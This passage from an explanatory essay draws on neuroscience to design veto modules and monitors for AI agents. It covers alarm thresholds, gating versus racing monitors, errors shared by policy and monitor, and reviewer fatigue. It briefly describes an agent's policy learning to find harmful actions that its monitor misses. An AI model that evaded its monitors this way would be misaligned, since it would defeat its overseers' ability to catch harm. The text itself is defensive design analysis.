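The man always did the task without stimulation first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. But the order was the same when the researchers stimulated the border, and the response did not change significantly. The result still comes from one man, who had lived with severe pain for decades and with the electrode for years.

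Stimulating areas outside the PAG can also cause panic. *Panic and fear induced by deep brain stimulation* describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had a panic attack when surgeons stimulated an area near the nucleus accumbens, far in front of the midbrain. Patients often don't notice stimulation of the amygdala itself. According to Emory Health Sciences, only one of nine patients who received it on one side of the brain felt anything, although the others' heart rates fell and they sweated more.

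A software error could activate a veto module's blocking function directly, much as an electrode can cause panic without a threat. The detector would still be working correctly, so testing it on more examples wouldn't reveal the error. The developer would have to check what evidence triggered each block and look for blocks that had none.

### Loss of restraint and sham rage

People with damage to the front of the brain can do things they would once have stopped themselves from doing. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his head in 1848. People who knew him described him as impulsive and unreliable afterwards. The damage was worst in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which connects in both directions with the amygdala and hypothalamus, according to *Understanding Emotions*. The bar also destroyed many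 of the fibres that link the frontal lobes with other areas, so the case can't show which loss changed his behaviour.

Frontotemporal dementia, in which the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, can have a similar effect over several years. Someone who was always polite may make crude remarks to strangers, take food from another diner's plate or spend money recklessly. Neurologists call this disinhibition, because the circuit that normally restrains such behaviour no longer works. The disease often damages the amygdala too, so some of the recklessness may come from a lack of fear.

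A card game devised at the University of Iowa in the 1990s shows that restraint can fail even when the reaction to harm survives. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues gave players four decks, two of which paid well but led to even larger losses. Healthy players learned to avoid these decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated after a loss but not before a risky choice, and they kept choosing the bad decks, some even after they could say which ones were bad.

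Bechara and Damasio concluded that the patients lacked a bodily warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks pay well at first and the losses come later. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played normally, so their difficulty may lie in giving up a choice that used to pay.

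Whichever explanation is right, the fault is in the planner. The counterpart in an AI agent is a policy that starts to propose harmful actions more often, perhaps after further training, while the veto module works as before. The number of harmful actions that take effect may hardly change at first, because the module blocks most of them. To notice the change, a developer has to count the harmful actions the policy proposes as well as those that take effect.

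In *sham rage*, by contrast, the defensive circuit is intact but has lost the areas that regulate it. The physiologist Philip Bard studied it in 1928 by removing the cortex of cats, along with varying amounts of the tissue beneath. A light touch could then make a cat arch its back, hiss, lash its tail and strike out with its claws, often at nothing. Its hair stood on end and its heart raced. Researchers called the rage "sham" because they doubted that an animal without a cortex could feel anger. The full display survived as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus was still connected to the brainstem, but only fragments of it remained when Bard cut below that part.

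These operations removed too much to show which area does the regulating. In 1948 Bard and Vernon Mountcastle reported that cats became unusually placid when they lost only the neocortex, the evolutionarily newer part of the cortex, but turned savage when they also lost older structures, including the amygdala. Klüver and Bucy's operation also removed the amygdala, but their monkeys lost their fear. The effect of losing an area therefore seems to depend on what else is missing.

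People with frontal damage still have most of their cortex, and they don't normally lash out at a light touch. Panic disorder may be a closer human parallel. *The Brainstem in Emotion* cites blood-flow measurements that suggest the cortex inhibits the PAG less in people with the disorder. Those measurements can't show whether weaker inhibition causes the attacks or results from them.

A veto module also depends on other components that regulate it, such as a service that lists which actions the user has authorised. If that service fails, the module may treat every action as unauthorised. Tests of the complete system won't reveal this, because the service is working while they run. To find the fault, the developer has to disconnect the service and then send only harmless actions. A module that can override the agent needs a stricter test than one that can only block, which will at worst halt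 the agent. For example, an emergency brake that has lost its regulator could stop a car in moving traffic.

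## Theory: where to set the threshold of a veto and how fast it must be

An alarm that is usually wrong can still have the right threshold. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that healthy defensive systems should produce many false alarms, not only those of people with panic disorder. He calls this the *smoke detector principle*, because people tolerate a detector that goes off for burnt toast so that it won't miss a fire. The calculation behind this principle is a starting point for setting a veto module's threshold.

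### Weighing a stop against the harm

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise and doesn't know whether a lion made it. Fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000. Let p be the probability that the lion is there, C the cost of fleeing and H the harm that fleeing avoids. Fleeing costs C whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs H if there is one, which averages out at p × H. Fleeing is therefore the better choice when

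p × H > C, or p > C / H

Here H is 100 times C, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If running prevented only half of the harm, H would be half as large and the threshold would double to 2%.

The same rule applies to a veto module. Suppose blocking an action costs $10 of a developer's time and a harmful action does $1,000 of damage. If the module blocks a hundred actions that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, it costs the developer $1,000 and prevents one harmful action on average, so the developer breaks even with 99 false alarms. If each action has a 5% chance of being harmful, the same $1,000 prevents $5,000 of damage on average, even though about 95 of the blocks are false alarms.

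In Nesse's lion example, 99% of responses to noises right at the threshold will be false alarms. Nesse gives this figure for all responses, but the animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share is lower. That share depends on how common the danger is and how well the animal can tell dangerous cues from harmless ones.

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse worked this out for a harm 1,000 times as bad as the response. He assumed that dangerous cues are stronger on average but overlap in strength with harmless ones. When 50% of cues came from real danger, 50% of responses were false alarms, and when 10% did, 89% were. Doubling the distance between the two kinds of cue lowered the 89% to 65%. This means the animal reacts to about 21% of harmless cues instead of 91%, though Nesse says the change improves things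 "only a little". A detector can therefore improve a lot while the share of its alarms that are false falls much less.

Nesse could not find data on how dangerous and harmless cues are distributed for any biological defence. The escape threshold measured in mice shows when they start to run, but not whether that is the best point to start.

### Why most stops are false when harm is rare

Suppose a coding agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its veto module stops 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative.

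| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 stopped actions are harmful, or about one in twelve. The module rarely stops a harmless action, but there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. The module is still well worth having, because at the prices used above, the stops cost $10,890 and prevent $90,000 of damage.

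Now suppose that further safety training cuts the number of harmful actions from 100 to 10. The same module would stop 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. This would cost about $10,090 and prevent $9,000 of damage, so the module would now cost more than it saves. The developer could raise its threshold so that it stops only the more suspicious actions, or find a detector that better distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.

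An average can also hide stops that do more harm than good. In the first case one stop in twelve was correct, far above the break-even point of one in a hundred. But some of those 1,089 actions may have looked only slightly suspicious, and blocking them may have done more harm than it prevented. To find out whether the threshold is too low, the developer has to look at the weakest alarms separately.

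### When the smoke detector principle fails

The principle applies to defences that do little harm compared with the harm they prevent, but not all defences are like this. A high fever can cause seizures, so Nesse expects the body to err towards too little fever when the right level is uncertain. Similarly, an emergency brake can cause a crash. If a false stop does half as much harm as the event it is meant to prevent, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%.

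Repetition can also change the calculation, because the rule fails when one stop increases the loss from the next. The rule can handle losses that simply add up, since the harm avoided adds up at the same rate. Nesse's example of towns that ban parking next to fire hydrants is of this kind. The chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000, and he suspects that the parking lost over the years outweighs what the ban saves.

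Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal in that position. It uses one unit of energy in each time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it can reproduce once it has stored ten units. In this model, the animal should flee less readily where predators are more common, because fleeing makes it hungrier and it will face the same danger when it next tries to eat. Standard theory predicts the opposite, and that prediction holds if the danger is likely to pass soon or if fleeing does not use up energy.

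An AI agent with a deadline is in a similar position if every block uses up time and the agent must attempt the same risky step later. But the agent's developer can cancel the task, whereas an animal can't give up eating. The model is therefore a reason to consider how a stop affects later steps, but only a weak reason to loosen a veto module in dangerous settings.

A person who reviews a veto module's alarms may learn to ignore them, as mice learn to ignore a looming disc. This learning takes place outside the module, so the developer may not notice it. If the reviewer approves nine out of ten flagged actions without reading them, an alarm prevents only a tenth of the harm it could. H then falls from $1,000 to $100, and the threshold should rise from 1% to 10%. A policy that keeps learning may also find actions that have the same harmful result but don't trigger the module. The log would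 then show fewer alarms while the harm continued.

False alarms can also make further false alarms more likely. According to Nesse, people who have had a panic attack react as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely. A veto module that treated its own past alarms as evidence of danger could become stricter after every false alarm.

Finally, the rule depends on accurate estimates of p and H. Suppose a database is the only copy and is worth $1 million. A module that values it at $1,000 will stop an action only when the chance of harm reaches 1%, although 0.001% would justify a stop. Nesse gives a biological example of a wrong estimate. When the heart is failing, the kidneys respond to the change in blood pressure by retaining fluid, as they would in dehydration, and this makes the heart failure worse. In the environment where this response evolved, dehydration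 was by far the more likely cause of the change.

### The race between acting and stopping

Even a correct decision to stop is useless if it comes too late. Psychologists study this timing with the *stop-signal task*. A volunteer presses a left or right key as soon as an arrow appears. On some trials, a stop signal follows after a short delay, and the volunteer tries not to press the key. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends a stop signal on 25% of trials, because volunteers start to wait for the signal if they expect it more often than that. The computer usually lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, until the volunteer succeeds about half the time.

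Logan and Cowan (1984) explained performance in such situations as a race. One process leads to the action, and the stop signal starts another that would prevent it. Whichever finishes first determines what happens, so stopping succeeds only if

stop-signal delay + stopping time < action time

A successful stop produces no key press, so the stopping time can't be observed directly, but the model can be used to estimate it. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* (Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which an ordinary key press took 430 milliseconds on average. The stop signal came after an average of 194 milliseconds, and volunteers managed to stop on about half of the trials. The stopping process must therefore have finished at about the time when half of ordinary presses are complete. Subtracting the signal's delay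 from that time gave an estimated stopping time of 217 milliseconds.

To see how the delay matters, imagine 100 presses with a similar average. Ten take 320 milliseconds, 15 take 360, 25 take 400, 20 take 440, 15 take 480, 10 take 520 and 5 take 560. The stopping time is always 217 milliseconds.

| Stop signal appears after | Stopping process finishes at | Presses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 94 ms | 311 ms | 100 |
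| 144 ms | 361 ms | 75 |
| 194 ms | 411 ms | 50 |
| 244 ms | 461 ms | 30 |
| 294 ms | 511 ms | 15 |

With a delay of 194 milliseconds, the stopping process finishes before the average press would, yet half of the presses still get through. A developer who compares only the average speeds of a monitor and an agent would miss this. The race model also predicts that the fast presses are the ones that get through. In the experiment, the presses that got through averaged 391 milliseconds and were faster than ordinary presses in 15 of 17 volunteers.

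Sometimes the stopping process never starts, which researchers call a trigger failure. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026) gives the example of children with ADHD, who typically stop at a normal speed but have more very slow stops, which the paper attributes to lapses of attention. Making a monitor faster would not help when it fails to run.

The model assumes that the two processes do not affect each other, but Weber and colleagues report that this assumption often fails, especially when the stop signal comes soon after the arrow. *Competing basal ganglia pathways* reports a better fit to people's behaviour from a model in which stopping depends on how far the action has progressed. Estimates of stopping time are therefore less exact than they look, but a stop must still arrive before the action to prevent it.

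### A fast pause and a slower cancellation

The brain has a fast route for stopping movements. The basal ganglia, a group of areas deep in the brain, hold movements back until they are wanted. Many signals from the cortex enter them through the striatum, but the *hyperdirect pathway* runs straight from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, which suppresses movement. *Locus coeruleus integrity correlates with inhibitory functions of the fronto-subthalamic 'hyperdirect' pathway* gives a signal speed of about 7 metres per second for this pathway, compared with 1.5 for the fibres to the striatum. In *Dopamine amplifies subthalamic long-latency responses to cortical stimulation*, the subthalamic nucleus of patients with Parkinson's disease responded 2.6 milliseconds after researchers stimulated the motor cortex. Sending the signal therefore takes very little of the roughly 200 milliseconds that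 people need to stop, which also includes the time to notice the stop signal.

Schmidt and Berke (2017), in *A Pause-then-Cancel model of Stopping*, proposed that the brain stops an action in two parts, with a fast "pause" that holds back movement in general and a slower "cancel" process that removes the particular action. In rats, cells in the subthalamic nucleus respond within about 15 milliseconds of a stop signal, long before the movement stops. *CBGTPy*, which describes a computer model of these circuits, explains that the pause may not be enough because it is brief and unselective, so the plan to move can build up again once the pause ends. In that model, a group of cells that send inhibitory signals back to the striatum cancels the action. Weber and colleagues describe versions of the theory in which the indirect pathway cancels it instead.

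Human evidence is divided. *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements* reports a two-step process in the subthalamic nucleus. First, any striking signal while a movement is being prepared briefly restores inhibition. The inhibition then continues or lifts, depending on whether the movement should go ahead.

Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the pause alone can stop a movement. They recorded electrical activity in the finger muscles on trisls in which a press began but never reached the key, and found that it ended on average 201 milliseconds after the stop signal. Allowing for the time signals take to reach the hand, the brain must have stopped sending the command at about 177 milliseconds. The general suppression of movement lasted until at least 180 milliseconds, so it could have stopped the press without a second process. In a second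 experiment with arm movements, muscle activity also ended well before the estimated stopping time. Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024) write in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* that researchers have identified few, if any, signs of a cancel process in the motor system.

Muscle recordings show when a command stops arriving, but they can't rule out a cancel process further upstream that keeps the plan from restarting. Weber and colleagues treat the question as open.

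A veto module can use two stages whichever account is right. Schmidt and Berke suggest that combining a fast mechanism with an accurate one may be a general way to balance speed and accuracy, and the threshold rule gives a separate threshold for each stage. If a pause of a few seconds costs 10 cents and a full block costs $10, a possible harm of $1,000 justifies a pause when its probability reaches 0.01% and a block when it reaches 1%. The module can therefore pause on weak evidence and gather more before it releases or blocks the action. This works only if the pause lasts until the second stage has finished.

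### Racing the action or holding it

Developers of software agents can avoid a race between the veto and the action by using a *holding gate*, which stops an action from starting until it has been judged. A *racing monitor* judges the action while it is under way. Anthropic's check on Claude Code's commands is a holding gate.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents offers both. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check on the user's request starts alongside the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time the check flags a problem. Developers can instead make the agent wait until the check has finished. They can also add a check that runs before every use of a particular tool. These tool checks do not cover some built-in tools, including the one for shell commands, which an agent could use to delete files. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends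 pausing for human approval before such commands.

Suppose a delete command takes 0.2 seconds and the check takes 2 seconds. A racing monitor always finishes too late, however accurate it is. A holding gate stops the command whenever its judgement is correct, but it delays every action, including harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions, the delays add up to almost 56 hours. Holding only the 2% of actions that are hard to undo would reduce that to just over an hour, but the developer would then depend on the rule that selects those actions, because any it missed would run unchecked.

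A gate also needs a rule for when no judgement arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out or is unavailable. But another OpenAI library by default treats a check that fails to run as having found no problem, which is the software equivalent of a trigger failure. Developers must switch on a strict mode to get an error instead.

Holding an action until it has been checked is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Emergency braking and a mouse's flight from a predator can't safely wait, so the check has to run while the action is under way. This is also good enough for a coding agent when the harm builds up slowly or the developer can fully undo the action.

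### When the policy and the monitor make the same mistakes

A gate gives the monitor time, but time doesn't help if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the policy. For example, a policy might face 10,000 situations, each with a tempting but harmful action, and choose that action in 1,000 of them (10%). The monitor would approve the harmful action in 500 of the 10,000 (5%). Harm occurs only where both err. If their errors are unrelated, the monitor approves 5% of the policy's 1,000 harmful actions, so 50 get through. If all 500 of the monitor's errors fall among those 1,000, 500 get through.

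Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the rate of joint failure is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

To measure ρ in practice, they had 15 language models judge whether the same claims were true and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these values to the imaginary policy and monitor.

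| Correlation between errors | Harmful actions that get through | Share of the policy's harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 50 | 95% |
| 0.26 | 220 | 78% |
| 0.36 | 285 | 71% |
| 0.69 (highest possible here) | 500 | 50% |

The monitor's own error rate is 5% in every row. A developer who tested it on harmful actions chosen independently of the policy would expect it to catch 95% of harmful actions, even if it caught only half of those the policy proposed. The tests therefore have to include harmful actions that the policy itself chose.

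Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a monitor from another model family made little difference to how often both models made the same mistake. With one kind of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another kind, the share was slightly higher across families. A less similar model may also be less accurate, which can cancel out the benefit. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the number of harmful actions that get through from 285 to 220. Halving the monitor's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 cuts it to 194.

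The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Adding monitors helps less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

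Their own experiment used fixed claims rather than agents' actions, so the correlations in the table are only a rough guide. They expect that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output, as a veto module does.

Developers can find some joint failures without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. A policy and a monitor would pass such a test if both wrongly treated a deletion as affecting only a local copy, so a developer would have to check what the command does to the server.

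## Arguments from the brain to the design of AI, and the objections

A monitor is less likely to repeat the policy's mistakes if it works differently, for example by following a few fixed rules instead of learning from the same data. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed AI designs that pair a flexible part with a simpler or fixed one, often citing the brain as a precedent. In most of these designs, the simpler part does something other than veto actions. It may give way to the flexible part, supply its goals or train it.

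### Robots built in layers

In the 1980s, robots usually passed information along a chain, from sensing to mapping to planning to movement, so a robot could not run until every part existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started with a complete control system that only kept the robot from touching objects. Once it worked, he never altered it. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third would make it head for distant places that looked reachable. Brooks planned further layers for building maps and reasoning about objects.

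In Brooks's *subsumption architecture* for robots, a higher layer can read the signals inside a lower one and replace them with its own. The lower layer keeps running, and its signals get through again whenever the higher layer sends nothing. This protects the robot if the planner is slow or crashes, but not if the planner sends a wrong command. A veto module would have to override the planner, but in this design the planner overrides obstacle avoidance.

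Brooks's robot also had a module, Avoid, that biased the plan. It treated each object the sonar detected as pushing the robot away, with a force a quarter as strong at twice the distance. It combined these forces with the intended heading and steered in the resulting direction, so obstacles changed the planned path without cancelling it.

*Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* (Prescott and Redgrave, 1996) compared Brooks's design with the defences of a rat. At the lowest level, the spinal cord pulls a paw away from something hot. The midbrain responds to threats that have not yet touched the animal, and triggers freezing, flight or attack depending on how far away the threat is. The amygdala lets learned cues trigger the same reactions, and the frontal cortex can suppress them once a cue no longer predicts harm. Each level has its own sensory input and still works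 when the levels above it are damaged.

The comparison assumes that higher levels act only on the outputs of lower levels. Prescott and Redgrave wrote that the comparison would be weaker if higher levels could "fiddle around" inside the lower ones, and they saw no sign of this in the rat's defences. But later work found that when a mouse learns to ignore a looming disc, input from its visual cortex leads to a lasting change in the vLGN, not just a momentary suppression of a signal.

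They also sketched, but had not built, a robot modelled on the rat. A bump sensor would trigger an emergency stop, sonar would steer the robot away from nearby obstacles, and a learning system would identify places where movement had been hazardous. Another layer would recognise a particular arrangement of obstacles as a goal and inhibit the avoidance, as a person in the dentist's chair suppresses the urge to pull away. A robot might need such a layer to dock with a charger, but an error in the layer could drive the robot into a wall. A cautious designer would let this layer suppress the sonar avoidance but not the emergency stop.

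Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) argued in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates* that vertebrates use the basal ganglia as a central switch to choose between competing actions, and suggested that robots could use something similar. One reason to use a switch is that it needs fewer links, as Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005) explain in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?* Letting each of n systems inhibit every other takes n(n − 1) links, while having each exchange signals only with a central switch takes 2n, so ten systems need 90 links without a switch and 20 with one.

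A switch that selects among competing actions resembles a veto module in that actions have to pass through it. But it selects the action with the strongest signal, so flight can lose to feeding. It therefore can't provide the hard limit needed to prevent irreversible harms.

### A fixed cost inside the planner

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which the fixed part supplies the planner's goals. A *world model* predicts the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. LeCun's 2022 slides call one part of the cost module "immutable" and "hard-wired". According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this part computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a hard-coded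 constraint. A trainable part, the critic, predicts later discomfort.

The cost module reduces all this to a single number, so a large enough reduction elsewhere can outweigh a broken constraint, just as a large enough reward outweighs fear in the model by Mahajan and colleagues. Locking the fixed part doesn't protect the critic's forecasts, which the planner depends on to account for later harm. A planner that searches widely for low-cost actions will also tend to find ones whose cost the module underestimates.

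LeCun (2023) later presented the design as "objective-driven AI". In August 2025, he responded to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI needs something like maternal instincts. LeCun wrote that engineers should hard-wire AI systems so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. His examples of guardrails included submission to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. He compared them to animal instincts.

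A guardrail can be stricter than a cost if the planner must reject any plan that violates it. But the planner still relies on its world model to predict violations. If the world model wrongly predicts that a command will delete only a local copy, the command will pass the guardrail. A veto module that checked the server directly could catch the mistake.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the fixed cost module. He accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on this module. Even if the module is immutable, engineers still have to work out what to put in it.

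### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's own account of the brain helps explain the difficulty. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two subsystems based on whether their parts learn from scratch. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, produces useless output at first and improves with experience. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, such as the one that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape.

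Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own senses. The visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't wire them to the circuit for running. The colliculus solves this with a built-in detector. A monitor that reads a policy's internal activity has a similar problem. Further training can change what that activity represents, so the monitor may stop working even though nobody has altered it. A monitor that reads the policy's commands avoids this problem.

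The steering subsystem can act alone, which Byrnes considers useful when a reaction must work from birth or a single mistake would be fatal. It also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. That role is closer to safety training than to a veto, because it changes which actions the animal is inclined to take.

The steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. A built-in circuit can respond to a growing shadow, but many of the harms an AI agent can cause involve learned concepts. Byrnes expects developers to copy the brain's learning algorithms and add whatever drives are easiest to write, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, which a capable system might satisfy by hacking into the bank. He writes that nobody knows how to implement a drive to do what a human supervisor wants, and he doesn't offer the brain as a ready-made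 safety design.

LeCun compares the amygdala to his fixed cost module, while Byrnes counts it among the parts that learn. The experiments with tones and shocks support Byrnes's view, since connections in the amygdala change as the animal learns which cues predict harm. The amygdala's nearest counterpart in an AI agent is a trained classifier, which can learn errors from bad examples. The colliculus and PAG are closer to a fixed rule, though experience adjusts them too. For example, PAG cells are easier to trigger for several minutes after repeated threats.

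### Brain-inspired safety without a veto module

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer, none of which is a separate veto module. One is to model the brain's sensory systems closely enough to copy their robustness, so that tiny changes to an image no longer fool a classifier. Others include simulating brains, training AI on brain data and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect AI systems.

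The proposal closest to Byrnes's is to work out the brain's reward functions, adopt the useful ones and leave out those behind behaviour such as aggression. But brain recordings may not reveal which goal a system has learned to pursue. Mineault and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models trained to predict the next word and models trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. An attempt to extract an animal's sense of danger from recordings could face the same ambiguity.

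They also warn against combining several goals in one weighted score. If the goals were Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, they expect that one law would dominate the others. Animals balance goals better, as when a thirsty zebra decides whether to drink from a waterhole with crocodiles in it. But a zebra that drinks accepts some risk of death in return for water, and a veto on irreversible harm would not allow that trade.

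The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a companion article to the roadmap, recommends copying useful computations instead of whole brains, because not everything about humans is safe. It concedes that neuroscientists understand many of the most relevant computations poorly, including how the brain balances competing rewards.

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a safer design without a guard module. The design would separate the networks that predict the world from those that choose actions, and give the predictor a copy of each action, as the brain's motor areas do. The system could then compare the predicted result with the actual one. With this separation, a veto module could also check the predicted result of a command before letting it run, though the predictor's errors would also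 affect its decisions.

### An old brain beneath a new one

Popular accounts often attribute defensive reactions to a "reptilian brain" beneath later additions, an idea that comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his description of "three interconnected biological computers", which he traced to reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals.

Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen rejected this picture in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). They argued that evolution modified parts that vertebrates already shared rather than stacking new structures on old ones, and that vertebrates don't form a ladder from simple to complex. *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that reptiles have counterparts of the mammalian limbic areas and cortex, which differ in size and proportion.

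Byrnes agrees that MacLean's theory is wrong but replies that his own division doesn't depend on which parts of the brain are older. In his view, the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learning subsystem and a simple steering subsystem, and both have since become more elaborate. Frog and human brains differ in the proportions of their parts. The telencephalon, which contains the cortex, makes up 22% of a frog's brain and 87% of a human's.

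This reply doesn't support the argument that a low-level circuit is trustworthy because evolution perfected it long ago and then left it alone. The midbrain has kept evolving, whereas Brooks never altered his bottom layer. In the two species of deer mice, for instance, the PAG responds differently to the same threat. A developer may have good reasons to freeze a veto module while the policy above it changes, such as protecting the module from tampering, but the brain is not a precedent for doing so.

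### Whether the layers can be separated

Some critics object to dividing the brain into separate systems at all. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* argues that the cortex and the regions below it work and evolve together so closely that cognition can't belong to either alone. *Refocusing neuroscience* criticises the separation of emotion from cognition, which it links to an old belief that people must suppress a "beast within".

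One reply comes from studies of brain damage. Humphries and colleagues cite rats that lost their forebrain connections but could still walk, groom and feed, and whose escape and defensive responses were intact. Prescott and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Brain Functional Architecture Through Robotics*, say the mark of a layered system is that removing a higher level doesn't fully disable the lower ones, but removing a lower level compromises those above it.

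Experiments on damaged brains show what the lower levels can do alone, while the critics describe an intact animal, in which the cortex constantly influences those levels, so both can be right. A veto module should likewise keep working when the policy fails, but it also has to resist a policy that is working well, which these experiments don't test.

Prescott and Wilson also discuss a theory that would explain the whole brain by a single principle, roughly that every level works to reduce prediction errors. If it is correct, the layers may all compute in the same way and differ only in speed and in what they predict. The brain would then offer less support for building a monitor on different principles from the policy. Prescott and Wilson expect, however, that future models will need to combine several kinds of mechanism.

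### Fear, speed and the amygdala

Joseph LeDoux's research helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre, a label he later rejected. He thinks the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex and not on the circuits that control defensive reactions, so a drug that reduces freezing may not make a patient feel less anxious. Michael Fanselow, a psychologist who helped develop the threat imminence continuum, disagrees and holds that the same circuit produces both the reaction and the feeling.

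An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Fanselow is right about animals, it doesn't follow that software has to feel anything to block a command.

In 2010, Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs challenged the supposed speed of the amygdala. LeDoux had shown that a tone can reach a rat's amygdala by a "low road" that bypasses the cortex, and many researchers assumed that primates have a similar shortcut for visual signals, through the colliculus. Pessoa and Adolphs found the evidence for this visual shortcut weak and proposed "many roads" instead. Visual signals also travel quickly through the cortex, by parallel routes that can skip stages, so an early response doesn't require a shortcut.

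In 2016, however, Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and his colleagues recorded from electrodes in patients' amygdalas and found responses to fearful faces after about 74 milliseconds, which they considered too early for the usual cortical route. The dispute has little bearing on how we explain the mouse's escape from a looming disc, because that signal can bypass the amygdala. But it does weaken speed as an argument for a separate module. A small classifier that reads the policy's activity partway through its computation might be just as fast, although a separate route can still work when the main one fails.

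Research from 2026 gives the amygdala another role, mediating between two ways of learning. Dartmouth's *The Brain's Primitive 'Fear Center' Is Actually a Sophisticated Mediator* uses the example of someone facing an unfamiliar coffee machine, who can repeat the button press that worked on a similar machine or go by a feature such as a blinking light. Jae Hyung Woo, Alireza Soltani and their colleagues used computational models to track how the brain weighs the two. With a damaged amygdala, the choice between them became more random and behaviour became more rigid.

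Woo says the team is not denying that the amygdala is involved in fear, so the work doesn't contradict the studies of S.M. But it suggests that losing the amygdala removes more than an alarm, which makes patients like her a less exact model of an agent without its veto module. It is also a reason not to copy the amygdala too closely. If one module both blocked actions and controlled how the policy learned, adjusting its threshold might also change that learning.

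### What remains of the case for a separate override

The objections don't refute a modest claim. An animal can have a fast defensive reaction that has its own sensory input and can work without the cortex. The reaction's threshold can change while detection stays the same. The evidence comes mainly from the colliculus and the PAG, and it doesn't depend on how old these areas are, whether the animal feels fear or how signals reach the amygdala.

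But planning or learning can override nearly all the reactions described so far, so they are poor precedents for a veto that the policy can never overrule. Breathing is a better precedent. A person can hold their breath, but not until they suffocate, because the brainstem makes them breathe again, if necessary after they faint. The brainstem can enforce this limit because rising carbon dioxide is a simple chemical signal that thinking can't change. Few of the harms an AI agent can cause produce such a clear signal.

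### How an AI agent differs from an animal

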